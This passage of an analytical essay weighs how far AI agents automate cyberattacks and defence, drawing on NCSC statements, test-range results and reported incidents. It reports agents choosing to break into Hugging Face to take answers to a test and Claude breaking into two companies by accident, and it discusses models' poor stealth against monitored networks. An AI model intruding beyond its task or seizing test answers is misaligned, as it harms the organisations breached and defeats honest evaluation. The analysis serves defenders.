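A test network comes with a set target and objective, and the test ends when the model reaches the objective. A spy or criminal has to decide what to attack, what to go after and when to stop. In the 2025 espionage campaign, people made those decisions, although Claude did rank the stolen material by intelligence value.

By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had chosen Hugging Face themselves and taken the material they wanted. But they already knew why the material mattered, because they were looking for answers to a test. A rival that stole Tarnbrook's drawings would still have to tell the current ones from the abandoned ones, understand the design, and build something from it without revealing where it came from. Evidence that a model got the files doesn't show that it could do these things.

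This limitation matters less for ordinary crime. Criminals can sell stolen passwords, and they can encrypt a company's files for ransom without understanding them. A criminal with modest aims can therefore automate a larger share of the work than an intelligence agency can.

### Who can automate more freely?

In September, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically* that attackers can use AI in ways that defenders cannot. He based the argument on two differences, which Martin describes.

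An attacker's program can usually detect whether it has succeeded, because an exploit either works or does not. Defenders have no such signal, since a week with no detected intrusions may mean that the defences worked, that nobody attacked, or that an intruder went unnoticed.

Mistakes also have different consequences for attackers and defenders. A failed exploit may do the attacker no harm, while a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the system it was meant to protect. Chismon wrote that board members would see little difference between that and a successful attack, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone". A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

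The Alias Robotics experiments fit this argument well. Their AI defenders often locked themselves out or made services unavailable, and they looked most successful when the score didn't count this damage.

But Chismon's two differences shrink once an attacker is inside a monitored network and needs to stay there. The attacker gets no confirmation that the defenders haven't noticed, and one careless action can end months of work. Automation therefore probably helps attackers most in finding flaws and breaking in, where results are clear and a failed attempt does little harm, and less in long espionage operations.

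In November the NCSC seemed to take the opposite view, writing in its annual review that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Defenders own the network, can install monitoring and can change the rules, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. The two views are compatible. Tarnbrook has the advantage of being able to separate its engineers' network from the office before anyone attacks, but it may not risk letting an AI agent rearrange the network at three in the morning. The NCSC also warned that defenders would have to invest to realise their advantage.

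The British government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of defensive AI agents, and plans to spend £70 million on a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in important systems. Chismon still advised organisations to begin with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports, and not to wait for agents to protect them.

### Do stealth and judgement still require people?

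Sceptics can make a good case that what test networks leave out matters. GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at exploitation in Irregular's tests but hardly better at evasion, so stealth does not seem to improve automatically with other hacking skills. Opus 4.6 did not hide its tracks even when told to behave like a stealthy state group. In the most ambitious real operations, people still chose the victims and often made the important decisions.

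Fast, automatic attacks also predate AI agents. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points out that the WannaCry ransomware spread by itself to between 3 and 16 million computers without a language model. On this view, much of what AI agents did in 2026 was an expensive version of an old technique, and people still did the difficult part of espionage.

The attack statistics at first seemed to support the sceptics. In a September article about Chismon's warning, the journalist Martin noted that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. This was Martin's observation, not an NCSC finding. In early November, experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

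The earlier lack of a rise was weak evidence, because criminals take time to adopt new tools and the quietest intrusions would be missing from the count. But the later rise does not refute the sceptics' main claim, since the attacks behind it were noisy and exploited old weaknesses.

The first argument for the opposing case is that many organisations have nobody watching. When Anthropic contacted two companies that Claude had broken into by accident, neither had noticed. An attacker does not need stealth at such a company, and WannaCry showed that automatic attacks can do enormous damage without any judgement. AISI also considers the results on Zero Energy a minimum.

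Models have also acquired other missing abilities quickly. In late 2025 Irregular still considered longer attack chains an effective barrier. A model completed a 32-step attack in April 2026, agents broke into a real company in July, and models had solved a hardened range by December. At each stage, a prediction that the remaining obstacle would last for years would have been wrong.

That record is a reason to expect progress, but evasion may be harder to learn than the earlier skills. A model gets immediate feedback when it fails to open a file, but it may get none when it trips a silent alarm. The missing feedback may slow progress without stopping it, since testers could tell a model afterwards what the defenders saw, and attackers could practise against copies of security products.

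Little evidence still supports the optimistic reading for organisations without active defenders. The sceptics still have the better evidence for organisations with a competent team on duty day and night, but nearly all the direct contests behind that evidence used a model that was ten months old by December.

### The NCSC's forecasts and its December call

The NCSC expects attackers of all kinds to use more AI by 2028. In its annual review, the agency considers it "highly likely" that by then someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports an NCSC forecast from June that attackers would likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology across that infrastructure.

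These forecasts are less dramatic than they may sound, because a ransomware attack would fulfil the first one even if AI had only a small part in it. The NCSC's underlying judgment, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), is that AI will probably make attackers faster, more efficient and able to attack more targets, while leaving their goals much the same. The agency bases such assessments partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders cannot check all of its reasons.

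The NCSC expected full autonomy sooner. In July it said attackers would "soon" be able to launch fully autonomous attacks covering every stage of an intrusion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense*. It worried that such attacks would give defenders fewer chances to respond.

In a call for action published on 1 December, the NCSC said it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. It expects open-weight models to reach comparable skill during 2027.

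The agency told organisations to take offline whatever does not need to be on the internet, to retire systems they cannot patch or monitor, and to install fixes on the rest within hours. It also warned that a risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. KBY Technologies notes that little of the advice is new.

The NCSC thinks defenders could probably detect attacks by the latest models. At Tarnbrook, detection would help only if someone was on duty to read the alert and was allowed to disconnect the technician's account before the attacker reached the shared server.
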